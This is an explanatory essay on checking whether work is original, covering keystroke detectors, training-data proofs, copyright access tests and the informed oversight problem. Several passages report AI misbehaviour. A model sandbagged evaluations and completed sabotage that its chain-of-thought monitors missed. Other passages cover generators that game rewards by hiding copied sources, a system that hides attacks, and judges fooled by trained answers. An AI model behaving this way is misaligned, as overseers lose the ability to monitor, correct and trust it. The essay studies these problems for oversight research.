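Crossley and colleagues' best model made three mistakes on 300 essays that it had not trained on, an accuracy of 99 per cent. Of the 150 composed essays, one was a false alarm according to the paper's table of results, but two were according to its discussion. In a group of 1,000 students of whom 950 composed their own essays, those rates would produce between 6 and 13 false accusations. The two misclassified writers described in the discussion had made almost no insertions, and their essays had no spelling or grammar errors. Crossley and colleagues suggest that the two writers may have used AI, or may have planned their sentences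 carefully before typing.

Unlike the people who retyped the essays, exam candidates have a reason to hide copying. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on real sessions of Duolingo's online English test. They used 12,000 samples from candidates whom proctors had caught using outside help and 126,000 from candidates with no known violations. They compared the models by how many cheats each one caught when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest candidates. Models that followed the sequence of keystrokes did better than models that used only totals and averages. But the proctors had relied partly on another AI detector to identify the cheats, and some undetected cheats may be among the supposedly honest candidates. The results therefore can't show how well the models find cheats whom the proctors missed.

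AI text is harder to detect from keystrokes when the writer rewords it. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, tested three models on several collections of keystrokes. The best model reached an F1 score of 97 per cent on people it had not been trained on, although most of that data involved no AI text. When students had reworded ChatGPT's answers as they typed, the F1 scores were between 76 and 87 per cent. The models also did worse on collections they had not been trained on, where one of them, CatBoost, scored between 63 and 88 per cent, depending on the collections.

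Mehta and colleagues then generated artificial logs that imitated the rhythm of real typing. Two of the three models classified more than 93 per cent of these as genuine, while the third rejected them all. After further training on forged logs, the first two also rejected them all. The result applies only to this kind of forgery, and the study assumes that students can't tamper with the recording software.

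*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) examines a pattern that may be harder to fake. People who are composing tend to pause longer before difficult words because they are still working out what to write. The correlation between a word's difficulty and the pause before it is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for retyping. Condrey, who works for Writerslogic, combined a version of this measure with six others and tested them on data from 4,971 writers. The AUC was 0.83 against a mixture of copied and forged sessions, which means a false session looked more genuine than a real one in about one comparison in six.

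Most keystroke measures vary too much within the same person for a teacher to reliably check a student's log against the student's earlier ones. In *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues analysed 8,576 writing sessions from two American middle schools and found that only a few measures, mostly of the timing within words, were even moderately stable from one task to the next. A sudden change in how a student pauses or revises may therefore reflect a new kind of assignment.

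Even a detector that always distinguished composing from retyping would miss borrowed ideas. If the student reads the website about alliances, closes it and explains its argument in her own words, she is composing, and her keystrokes will look like it.

### What a complete session log leaves out

A log of an AI system's session also doesn't show what the system drew from its training data, which for a language model can include exact wording. Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, and a complete log of that session would have contained a short prompt and no retrieved documents.

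A recording of George Harrison writing "My Sweet Lord" would not have shown which songs he had heard before. The developer of a model can supply a list of its training data, but outsiders then need a way to confirm that the list is accurate.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a method a proof-of-training-data. They define it as any protocol by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a given set of parameters. A check of a commercial model could work like this:

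1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training data and commits to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the parameters at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data and the saved copies, and checks the data against the hash.
4. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results.
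5. The verifier also tests whether each saved copy has an unusually low loss on the documents that it should have just processed.

Choi and colleagues developed ways to carry out the seed commitment and the last test. Without the commitment, a developer could try many seeds and keep one that made a false record look right. The last test works because models temporarily overfit: their loss on a document drops when they train on it, then partly rises again. If a developer lists a document but never trained on it, the drop will be missing. In the researchers' experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning, an earlier method.

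In a dispute about copying, a document that the developer used but left off the list is more worrying. The overfitting test is little help because the verifier doesn't know which document to test. Repeating the training can reveal hidden data, since the parameters will come out differently. But small rounding differences between computers also change the parameters, and the effect of a few hidden documents might be no larger.

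Repeating the training is also expensive. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier can afford to repeat 50, chosen at random. If the developer added hidden data in only one interval, the verifier has a 5 per cent chance of checking it. The chance of checking at least one affected interval rises to about 90 per cent if the hidden data is spread over 45. The verifier also needs access to the data and the parameters, which most companies keep secret.

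A verified list of a commercial model's training data would let a trusted party search that data much as anyone can search OLMo's. The developer could also use a Merkle tree to prove that an exact passage was absent without publishing the rest of the list, but this would not rule out a paraphrase. If the list includes text written by another language model, tracing that text further would also require the other model's training data.

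### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning for a proof mentions Schwartz's paper on Möbius bands, a checker knows to compare the proof with that paper. This is one attraction of Christiano's proposal that the generator show its work. But a chain of thought is no more reliable about sources than a model's answer to a direct question.

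Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, which defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

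OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and includes incriminating information there less often. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests like these. It found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

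These tests covered sabotage and deliberate underperformance rather than copying, so they are only indirect evidence about sources. Still, if a model can carry out sabotage without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, then not finding a source in that reasoning is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. A source that does appear is still a useful lead, because a checker can compare it with the work.

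AI models could leave even less of a record of how they produced a work. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing any of it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

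### Privacy, burden and people without logs

Process records reveal much more than the finished work does. Grammarly Authorship collects the text, pasted material and the prompts a student gives to ChatGPT. Tarleton State University says this data stays encrypted on the student's device until she opens the report. Keystroke timing can also help identify a person. Niu and colleagues built a system that uses typing and mouse movements to recognise when the same person has taken several exams. Condrey proposes rounding keystroke times to 5 milliseconds, which should blur a person's typing rhythm while preserving the longer pauses for thought. His figures for the gain in privacy are projected rather than measured.

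Keeping these records also restricts how people work. Griffith University's *What is Turnitin Clarity?* tells students to draft, edit and revise inside Clarity wherever possible, and warns that they need a reliable internet connection. The University of California, Los Angeles tried Clarity for two terms in 2026. According to its *Turnitin Clarity* page, the trial is over, but the university has not yet published the findings.

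Some honest writers can't produce a convincing log. Someone who dictates leaves no keystrokes for her first draft, and someone who writes on paper and then types it up will look like someone copying another person's work. Condrey warns that the measures may also misjudge people who write in a second language, type on a phone or have a motor impairment, and says his study doesn't establish how well they work for these groups.

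If most students submit logs, teachers may suspect those who don't. Suppose 100 students in a group of 1,000 copied their essays. Of the 900 honest students, 80 per cent submit a convincing log, and so do 30 per cent of the copiers, by forging one or carefully retyping the copied text. Copiers then make up 4 per cent of the 750 students with a log and 28 per cent of the 250 without one. A teacher who treated a missing log as proof of copying would wrongly accuse 180 honest students.

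## Restricting what the author could have seen

Suppose the teacher makes her class write the essay in a locked room, without phones or books. If a student has never read a classmate's essay and it never enters the room, any resemblance between the two is a coincidence. The teacher doesn't have to look for disguised copying, because nobody can paraphrase or translate a text without having it in some form. But she must know everything that went into the room, including what the students had read beforehand.

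### Access in copyright law

US copyright law already works partly this way. As Cohen (2025) explains in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, a plaintiff proves copying by showing two things:

- Access: the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work, for example because it was online.
- Substantial similarity: the defendant's work is substantially similar to the plaintiff's.

The plaintiff has to show that copying is more likely than not. If the works are strikingly similar, the plaintiff may not have to prove access separately, but a defendant who created the work independently, like either of the two poets, has not infringed.

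The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so if neither side has good evidence, the defendant wins without having to show that the work is original. A teacher without good evidence either way has no reason to accuse the student, but she also can't certify that the essay is original.

### Clean rooms

Since so much is online, few authors can credibly say that they had no access to a work. A company that expects a lawsuit can arrange for its programmers to be able to say so. In clean-room development, it divides the work between two teams:

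1. One team studies a competitor's program and writes a specification of what it does.
2. The company removes from the specification anything that copyright protects, such as lines of code.
3. Another team, whose members have never seen the competitor's code, writes a new program from the specification.
4. The company records everything that passes between the teams.

The specification for the function that finds marks above the class average might say "return every mark above the mean, in the original order". A programmer who had seen only that sentence could well write the third student's two-line version.

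Elkins's (1990) guide for lawyers, *NEC v. Intel*, describes a clean-room process as having "conditions guaranteeing independent design and foreclosing the possibility of copying". The guarantee covers only code, since the specification is meant to pass on the original's ideas. It also fails if anyone on the second team already knows the original, which was Pilgrim's complaint about the chardet rewrite.

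In the case Elkins discusses, a clean room served as a comparison instead. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the tiny instructions built into a processor. For the trial, an engineer received the hardware but neither company's microcode, and wrote his own. According to Tech Monitor, NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If somebody who has never seen Intel's microcode writes something similar, the hardware may explain the similarity.

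Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that the court considered the clean-room version "persuasive evidence" for NEC. That version did not show what NEC's engineers had seen. NEC had reverse-engineered Intel's code, so the clean-room version helped only on similarity.

### Near access-freeness

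A language model has had access to everything in its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose comparing it with a model that has not. For each copyrighted work C, they assume a "safe" model whose developer trained it without access to C. In the strictest version of their definition, the deployed model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

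```
p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)
```

If the safe model gives each token in a 100-token passage from C a probability of 1/16, the whole passage has a probability of (1/16)¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. If k is 10, the deployed model can output it with a probability of at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹¹⁷.

The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as all paraphrases of the passage. If the paraphrases have a combined probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ under the safe model, the deployed model produces one of them with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁹⁰. This limit holds even if nobody lists the paraphrases, which the designer of a filter would have to do.

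Short ideas get much less protection. If the safe model would produce an idea once in 1,000 attempts, k = 10 allows the deployed model to produce it with up to 1,024 times that probability. That limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every work, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

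| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage memorised by model 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage memorised by model 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary sentence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Another ordinary sentence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The combined model never outputs either memorised passage. It gives no output more than twice the probability that either original model gives it, so k is 1.

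In a small experiment with language models of 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.228 bits per token. That is about 23 bits over 100 tokens, so keeping k fixed at 10 would be hard for long texts. But the models' uncertainty about the next token averaged 3.2 bits, or 322 bits over 100 tokens, so a long copy would still be extremely unlikely if the averages held at every step.

### Why the definition does not settle the matter

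In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that near access-freeness is both too strict and too lenient for copyright law. It is too strict because the law lets authors take ideas and facts from a protected work, and sometimes even its wording. The rap group 2 Live Crew used much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody, and the US Supreme Court ruled in the group's favour. A model trained without Orbison's song would almost never write that parody, so a near access-free model could almost never write it either. This strictness matters less to a teacher, who may object to uncredited borrowing that copyright law allows.

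The definition is too lenient when a work's content also appears in other documents. Andy Warhol made 16 pictures of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. If a developer removed her photograph from the training data but kept Warhol's pictures, the "safe" model could still reproduce what was original in the photograph. Vyas and colleagues' method can allow for this if the developer knows that at most m documents contain material from any one work, because splitting the data into m + 1 parts is then enough. For a passage that 10,000 web pages quote, that could mean 10,001 parts.

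Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that a defendant can't escape liability by showing he would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

Cohen objects that a near access-free model can still copy word for word. Suppose a passage is 400 bits long. The deployed model answers the prompt "part 1" with the first 10 bits, "part 2" with the next 10, and so on. The safe model answers every prompt with 10 random bits, so it gives each possible answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The deployed model gives the right answer a probability of 1, which is 2¹⁰ times as much. It therefore satisfies the definition with k = 10, yet 40 prompts recover the whole passage.

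The method of combining two models can fail after a single prompt. Suppose model 1 always outputs a certain children's book when given a summary of its ideas. Model 2 was not trained on the book and gives its text a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, then scales the results to sum to 1. The smaller probability is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ for the book and 0 for everything else, so the combined model outputs the book with certainty. This violates no theorem, because k is 400 for this prompt, but a k that large does not prevent copying. Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if it lets users who know only a work's ideas copy the work.

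Cohen constructed these examples to fail and accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings. The examples show that the definition alone isn't a guarantee.

### Cohen's alternative and differential privacy

Cohen's replacement, clean-room copyright protection, considers everything a user does with a model, including repeated prompts. It compares the real model with an imaginary clean-room model, trained in the same way but without a certain work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with a probability of at most β using the clean-room model copies with a probability of at most κ using the real one. The definition doesn't protect someone who pastes in a book and asks the model to repeat it, because she would copy with the clean-room model too.

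Differential privacy is one way to meet this definition. It is a property of training methods that limits the effect of any single document, usually by adding random noise. Including or leaving out one document may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stricter limit. (A common variant also allows a small additional difference, which is left out here.)

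Cohen proves that such training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no copyrighted work has more than one item derived from it, counting the work itself. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, the guarantee is

```
κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β
```

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10 per cent risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for these two cases, which don't follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee might be enough for the toast but not for the novel. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest and expects that further assumptions could improve it.

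Nobody can measure β, not even the user. Cohen also considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general language model from scratch. A dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible and could be enough to adapt an existing model, but the guarantee would then cover only those items.

### Openly licensed training data

Developers can also restrict the training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and the 7-billion-parameter Comma models trained on it. The developers report that these models perform about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The strongest models are trained on much more text, so the comparison doesn't show that open data could replace all of their training data.

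A licence gives permission to copy but doesn't show whether an output is a copy. Barmina and colleagues found that Comma reproduces long runs of its training text. If the student hands in such a passage as her own, she has plagiarised it, even if the licence allowed her to use it. Vyas and colleagues suggest a carefully checked, licensed dataset as one source of safe models. Cohen replies that this isn't enough, because a licensed parody or adaptation can contain protected parts of another work that the developer has no licence for.

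### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before 1914 can't have copied anything written later. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its training corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed the library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes that modern cataloguing had added. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers made up almost entirely of words from the old documents, since answers by a modern model would have brought in modern language.

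To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as recall only if it gave the right year and correct information beyond the question:

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

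When the year didn't have to be right, Talkie recalled 0.9 per cent of later events and TypewriterLM 0.6 per cent.

These low rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the models also fail to recall most of the events they were supposed to learn about. TypewriterLM's 0.1 per cent is about one event out of 1,168. If it recalls leaked events as rarely as permitted ones, one recalled event suggests that about 16 leaked into the training data.

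Text from after the cutoff has certainly leaked into some models' training data. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Talkie correctly named who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

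The restriction also costs ability. These are scores on two multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25 per cent:

| Model | Hard school science questions | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, from 2025 | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scores lower than Qwen3-4B on everyday questions, despite having almost twice as many parameters. Part of the gap comes from modern wording. When the researchers rewrote some of the questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40.0 per cent and Qwen fell to 54.0, narrowing the gap from about 30 points to 14. TypewriterLM still could not write the student's essay, because its training data stop the year before the First World War began.

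Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. In one *ExAnte* (2025) test, about 87 per cent of answers from GPT-4o and from Claude relied on later knowledge when the prompt did not mention a time limit. Instructions and self-checks reduced this share in some tests, but on one set of questions Gemini stayed at about 90 per cent under most conditions.

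Removing a text, such as a Harry Potter book, from a model's training data doesn't remove what other texts say about it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how a model can learn the answer to a forecasting question from later reports, even if the question never appears in its training data.

### What restriction certifies

If the teacher could confirm that a model's training data contained neither the classmate's essay nor anything derived from it, she would know the model didn't learn the essay in training. The model could still have copied from any document it was allowed to see. First Proof's contributors kept their solutions offline, but AI systems still adapted a published proof without proper credit.

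The student can also undo the restriction by pasting the classmate's essay into the prompt. Vyas and colleagues discuss the prompt "print the following text", followed by a copyrighted work. The safe model is as likely to repeat the work as the deployed one, so near access-freeness allows the copying. They consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes in. But the teacher would need to see the prompts as well as the training data.

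A model with web access can retrieve anything online at the time of writing, unless the operator turns access off or limits it to approved pages. *TEMPO* (2026) compares methods for keeping later information out of a model's answers, including a search tool with a strict date filter. Such a filter controls only what the model retrieves, not what it learned in training. It also relies on the pages' listed dates, and a page may have changed since its listed date.

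## What an overseer must know to reward original work

Only someone who controls a model's training can keep a source out of its training data. An overseer who receives only a finished essay lacks that control but must still decide how much to reward it. In 2016 Paul Christiano named this the informed oversight problem and gave plagiarism as one example.

### Christiano's argument

A generator, A, receives a task x and produces a work y, and an overseer, B, gives A a reward, B(x, y). B wants works that are good by some standard U, which here includes originality. Training pushes A towards U only if B can estimate U at least as well as A can.

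In the library example, A may use the books as material for its analysis but may not copy them. Suppose the library has a million books and each takes an hour to read. A can spend an hour reading one book and then reword it. If B suspects copying but has no clue to the source, it has to read half a million books on average to find the right one. B might write better essays than A and still be unable to tell a reworded book from A's own work, and rewording takes A less effort than writing something original.

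Christiano wanted slow, capable overseers to train faster systems, so he was interested in overseers that are already smarter than the generator. The example implies that being somewhat smarter isn't enough. The overseer may need hundreds of thousands of times the generator's reading capacity, or some information about what the generator did.

He also gave a toy model in which A and B can only put questions to an oracle, a black box with fixed random answers, and the cost of any task is the number of questions. Here is a version in which x has 20 bits:

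- For any string y, the oracle returns a 20-bit code. B wants a string whose code is x.
- An honest A tries random strings until one has the right code. Each has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, so this takes about a million questions.
- The oracle also has a second function. Given x and any 160-bit string r, it returns a ready-made y with the right code. B doesn't want these strings, but A can get one with a single question.

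B's simple test is to ask for the code of y, and both kinds of string pass. To expose the cheat, B has to find the r that produced y among 2¹⁶⁰ candidates. Even with a trillion times as many questions as an honest A asks, B's chance of finding r would be less than one in 10³⁰. In the hash example, honesty took the generator no extra work. Here cheating takes almost a million fewer questions, so training can push the generator toward it.

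### Paying the generator to disclose its sources

B could ask A for a report on how it made the work and pay for useful reports:

```
reward = score for the work + w × information in the report
```

The weight w is hard to set. Suppose an original essay scores 0.7, while a copy of a famous critic's essay scores 0.9 if B doesn't know the source and 0.2 if B does. Naming the source counts as 1 unit of information, and whoever wrote the original essay has nothing comparable to report.

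| Weight w | Original essay | Copy, source hidden | Copy, source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With a weight below 0.7, A does best to copy and hide the source, and above 0.7, to copy and confess, so the original essay is never its best choice. A commenter on Arbital's page makes the same objection, that if A chooses both the work and the report, it will choose works that give it a lot to report.

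In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), Saunders suggested that the overseer, B, should remember earlier reports and reward A only for new information. The first time A uses a trick and explains it, A gets the full score for the work and an extra reward for the explanation. The second time, B recognises the trick and gives a low score. Each task is a separate episode in training, so A gains nothing by keeping a trick secret for later.

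The explanations have to help B with more than one work. An explanation like "I translated each sentence into French and back" would let B look for the same trick in other essays, while "I reworded this book" exposes only one book out of a million. Saunders adds that A might be able to use a trick long before it can explain it, and that rewarding each kind of explanation only once would make A harder to train.

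### A penalty scaled to the chance of detection

Saunders had also proposed a way to deter copying without catching most of it. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, B draws a few books at random and compares them with the essay. If B finds a book the essay copied, it imposes a penalty large enough to make up for the times it would have missed the copying. He takes this principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger if it is less certain.

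Suppose the library has 100,000 books, B reads 100 of them, and B always recognises a copy when it has the source in hand. The chance of detection, p, is then 0.1 per cent. If A gains 1 from an undetected copy, then

```
expected reward for copying = (1 − p) × 1 − p × penalty
```

The expected reward for copying is negative if the penalty is above 0.999/0.001, or 999. With a penalty of 1,500, it is about −0.5, even though B misses 999 copies in 1,000.

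The scheme fails if B wrongly flags even a small share of original essays. If an original essay also earns 1 and B flags 0.05 per cent of them, the expected reward for honest work falls to 0.25. Above about 0.067 per cent, the expected reward is negative, and A does better to hand in nothing. At 0.1 per cent, B flags originals as often as copies, so any penalty that deters copying also deters original work.

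A also has to learn about a punishment that it hardly ever receives. If A copies 500 times during training, there is a 61 per cent chance that B catches none of the copies, in which case A learns that copying is rewarded. Saunders's proposal assumes that A has an accurate model of how B sets the reward, so it can calculate the expected loss without ever being punished. A system that learns only from the rewards it receives can't do that. In the oracle model, where B might test one string r for each work, the penalty would have to be about 10⁴⁸.

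Even a generator that understands the rule may be unsure whether it has broken it, because it hasn't read the whole library either. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* gives the example of choosing between an analysis of Shakespeare and an analysis of an obscure blog post. Suppose A thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its Shakespeare essay resembles ten books it has never seen. B would find one of the ten about 1 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,500 = 0.3. A thinks the blog post essay has a 0.1 per cent chance of resembling a single book, which B would find about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is only 0.001 × 0.001 × 1,500 = 0.0015. A will therefore write about the blog post even if B would much rather read about Shakespeare.

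The generator also has an incentive to produce essays whose possible sources are hard to find. Saunders would therefore set the penalty according to the chance of detecting that kind of copying. For the Shakespeare essay, the chance is ten times higher, so the penalty would be 150 and the expected loss 0.03. Expected losses would then be proportional to the chance of copying, not to the chance of getting caught. But B would have to know how many books could expose each essay, which Saunders concedes is unrealistic. He suggests using a lower bound instead, which would solve part of the problem.

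In the Shakespeare example, B punishes A for resembling books that A has never read. A's work is still original, even though it isn't novel. Unlike A, B has to guess which books A has read.

### Why not reject whatever the overseer doesn't understand?

When a sceptic asked in online discussions of the problem why it matters whether an AI can produce original art, Christiano gave an example with higher stakes. An overseer asks an AI system to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack is visible. The system can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not know whether the system stopped an attack or hid it, just as B can read every word of an essay and not know its source.

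The sceptic also asked why B couldn't give a low reward to anything it doesn't understand, or ask A for an explanation. Christiano gave two reasons against the low reward. First, some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who rejects them all gets a much less useful system. Second, no clear line separates the actions B understands from the rest, because every action has some consequences that B can foresee and others that it can't. An explanation helps only if A has a reason to give the true one, and rewarding A for convincing B doesn't give it one.

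The first reason is weaker for essays than for network security. A school could refuse every essay that comes without drafts and notes, and it would lose some good essays but no essential service. The second reason applies fully, because B can understand and approve of every sentence in an essay and still not notice that the sentences came from a book.

Christiano later stated the requirement more generally, saying that B should be able to work out everything A knows about how good A's action is. This is narrower than understanding everything A does. Someone who fits a straight line to data by computer probably knows everything the line captures about the data, even if she couldn't have found the line by hand. The requirement is hard to meet for a large model, because it may have learned patterns from enormous amounts of data that B has never noticed.

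### What training does to the overseer's mistakes

Training can make a generator's copying harder to catch even if the generator doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose it sometimes copies, using ten kinds of disguise equally often, and B recognises nine of them. Before training, B catches 90 per cent of the copies. Training makes the nine recognised disguises rarer and the tenth more common, until nearly all the remaining copies use the tenth. B then catches almost none of them, although it still recognises the same nine disguises.

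Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make this argument about AI systems that do safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Human approval shapes these systems in training, so their remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for. The paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure the effect.

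*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested how well a model can judge answers, though for correctness rather than originality. Zhou trained language models on school maths problems and had a model judge their answers without seeing the correct ones. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but only 20 per cent were correct. A panel of three judges from different model families still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers that training had produced, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem either.

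When the judge no longer depended on the answer it was shown, the rate of wrongly accepted answers stayed at zero. This is possible for maths problems because a judge can solve them independently and compare the results. B can't do the same for originality, because it can't work out where an essay came from before reading it.

### Experiments that reward novelty

Several recent projects have used some measure of novelty in training. What each one teaches depends on what the measure leaves out.

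*ParaPO* (2025) trains a model to prefer paraphrases of passages it has memorised over the passages themselves. This makes sense as a way to stop models from repeating their training data word for word. But an overseer who treated the absence of verbatim matches as evidence of originality would accidentally teach the model the same habit of rewording its sources.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a novelty reward that depends on more than wording. A program searches online for papers related to each research idea and measures how far the idea's embedding is from theirs. The model receives the reward if the resulting score is above 5 out of 10. After training, Qwen3-8B's novelty score on the paper's benchmark rose from 49.36 to 62.06.

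Part of that gain may reflect only the choice of measure. *DeepInnovator* (2026) explains that half of the benchmark's novelty score is itself the embedding distance between an idea and existing papers. The other half comes from a language model that compares the idea with a reference answer. A model can increase the distance by having a new idea or by describing an old one in unfamiliar terms, as the "resonance graph" proposal did. It also loses no points for copying a paper that the search misses.

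Rewards can also measure novelty against a model instead of a collection of documents. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) uses a frozen reference model to compute both the value and the originality of each output. A passage copied from a source that the reference model hasn't learned could receive a high originality score.

*ExTra* (2026) compares each solution to a problem with the model's own earlier solutions, and gives a novelty bonus only to correct ones. The bonus is meant to make the model explore, so a solution copied from a textbook could receive it if the model hadn't used that solution before. Measuring novelty by runs of four tokens encouraged the model to paraphrase. Embeddings worked better, but giving novelty too much weight hurt performance. Saakyan and colleagues also found that n-gram novelty is a poor guide to creativity.

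Some developers instead ask a language model whether an idea is new. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested such judges on research questions. The researchers reconstructed 1,434 questions that real computer science papers had addressed, and asked models to write their own questions from the same background papers. The judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the real ones. Human experts preferred the real ones and found many of the models' questions narrow, or too close to a single background paper. The judges mostly missed these flaws unless asked about them directly.

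In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), the judges made a different error, rating too many ideas as moderately novel. The researchers extracted a novelty estimate from the judge's internal state while it was reasoning, then gave the judge that estimate before it answered. This improved the ratings by 22 per cent over strong alternatives. So a judge's internal state can contain better information about novelty than its verdict does, and the same could be true of a generator. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't give to outsiders.

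In an August 2026 experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents proposed training methods to make models less prone to flattery and power seeking. In one version, an agent could test a method only if a judge rated it surprising enough. The judge could search the web and was told to name earlier papers. According to a judge's ratings, this filter made the winning methods more novel than both the unfiltered ones and a human idea. The filtered methods also worked better than the unfiltered ones against flattery and equally well against power seeking.

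Agents could resubmit to the filter as often as they liked, using one iteration each time. If a disguised old idea had a 5 per cent chance of passing the judge on each attempt, it would have a 64 per cent chance of passing within 20 attempts. The results don't show that this happened, but the novelty ratings couldn't reveal it because they come from the same kind of judge.

### Rewarding a match instead

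In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a model the research question behind a published paper and rewarded the model if its idea matched the paper's method. They avoided judging novelty because language models recognise similarity more reliably. They say the papers they chose appeared after the model's training data ended. If so, the model couldn't have copied them, and a match is an independent rediscovery. This method can therefore reward an idea that is original but not novel, as in the case of the two poets.

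The argument depends on the dates. The training papers came from a conference held in May 2024, and many such papers go online months before the conference. The model, Qwen 2.5, came out in September 2024, so its training data may already have included some of them. A match also can't show that the model took nothing from other papers.

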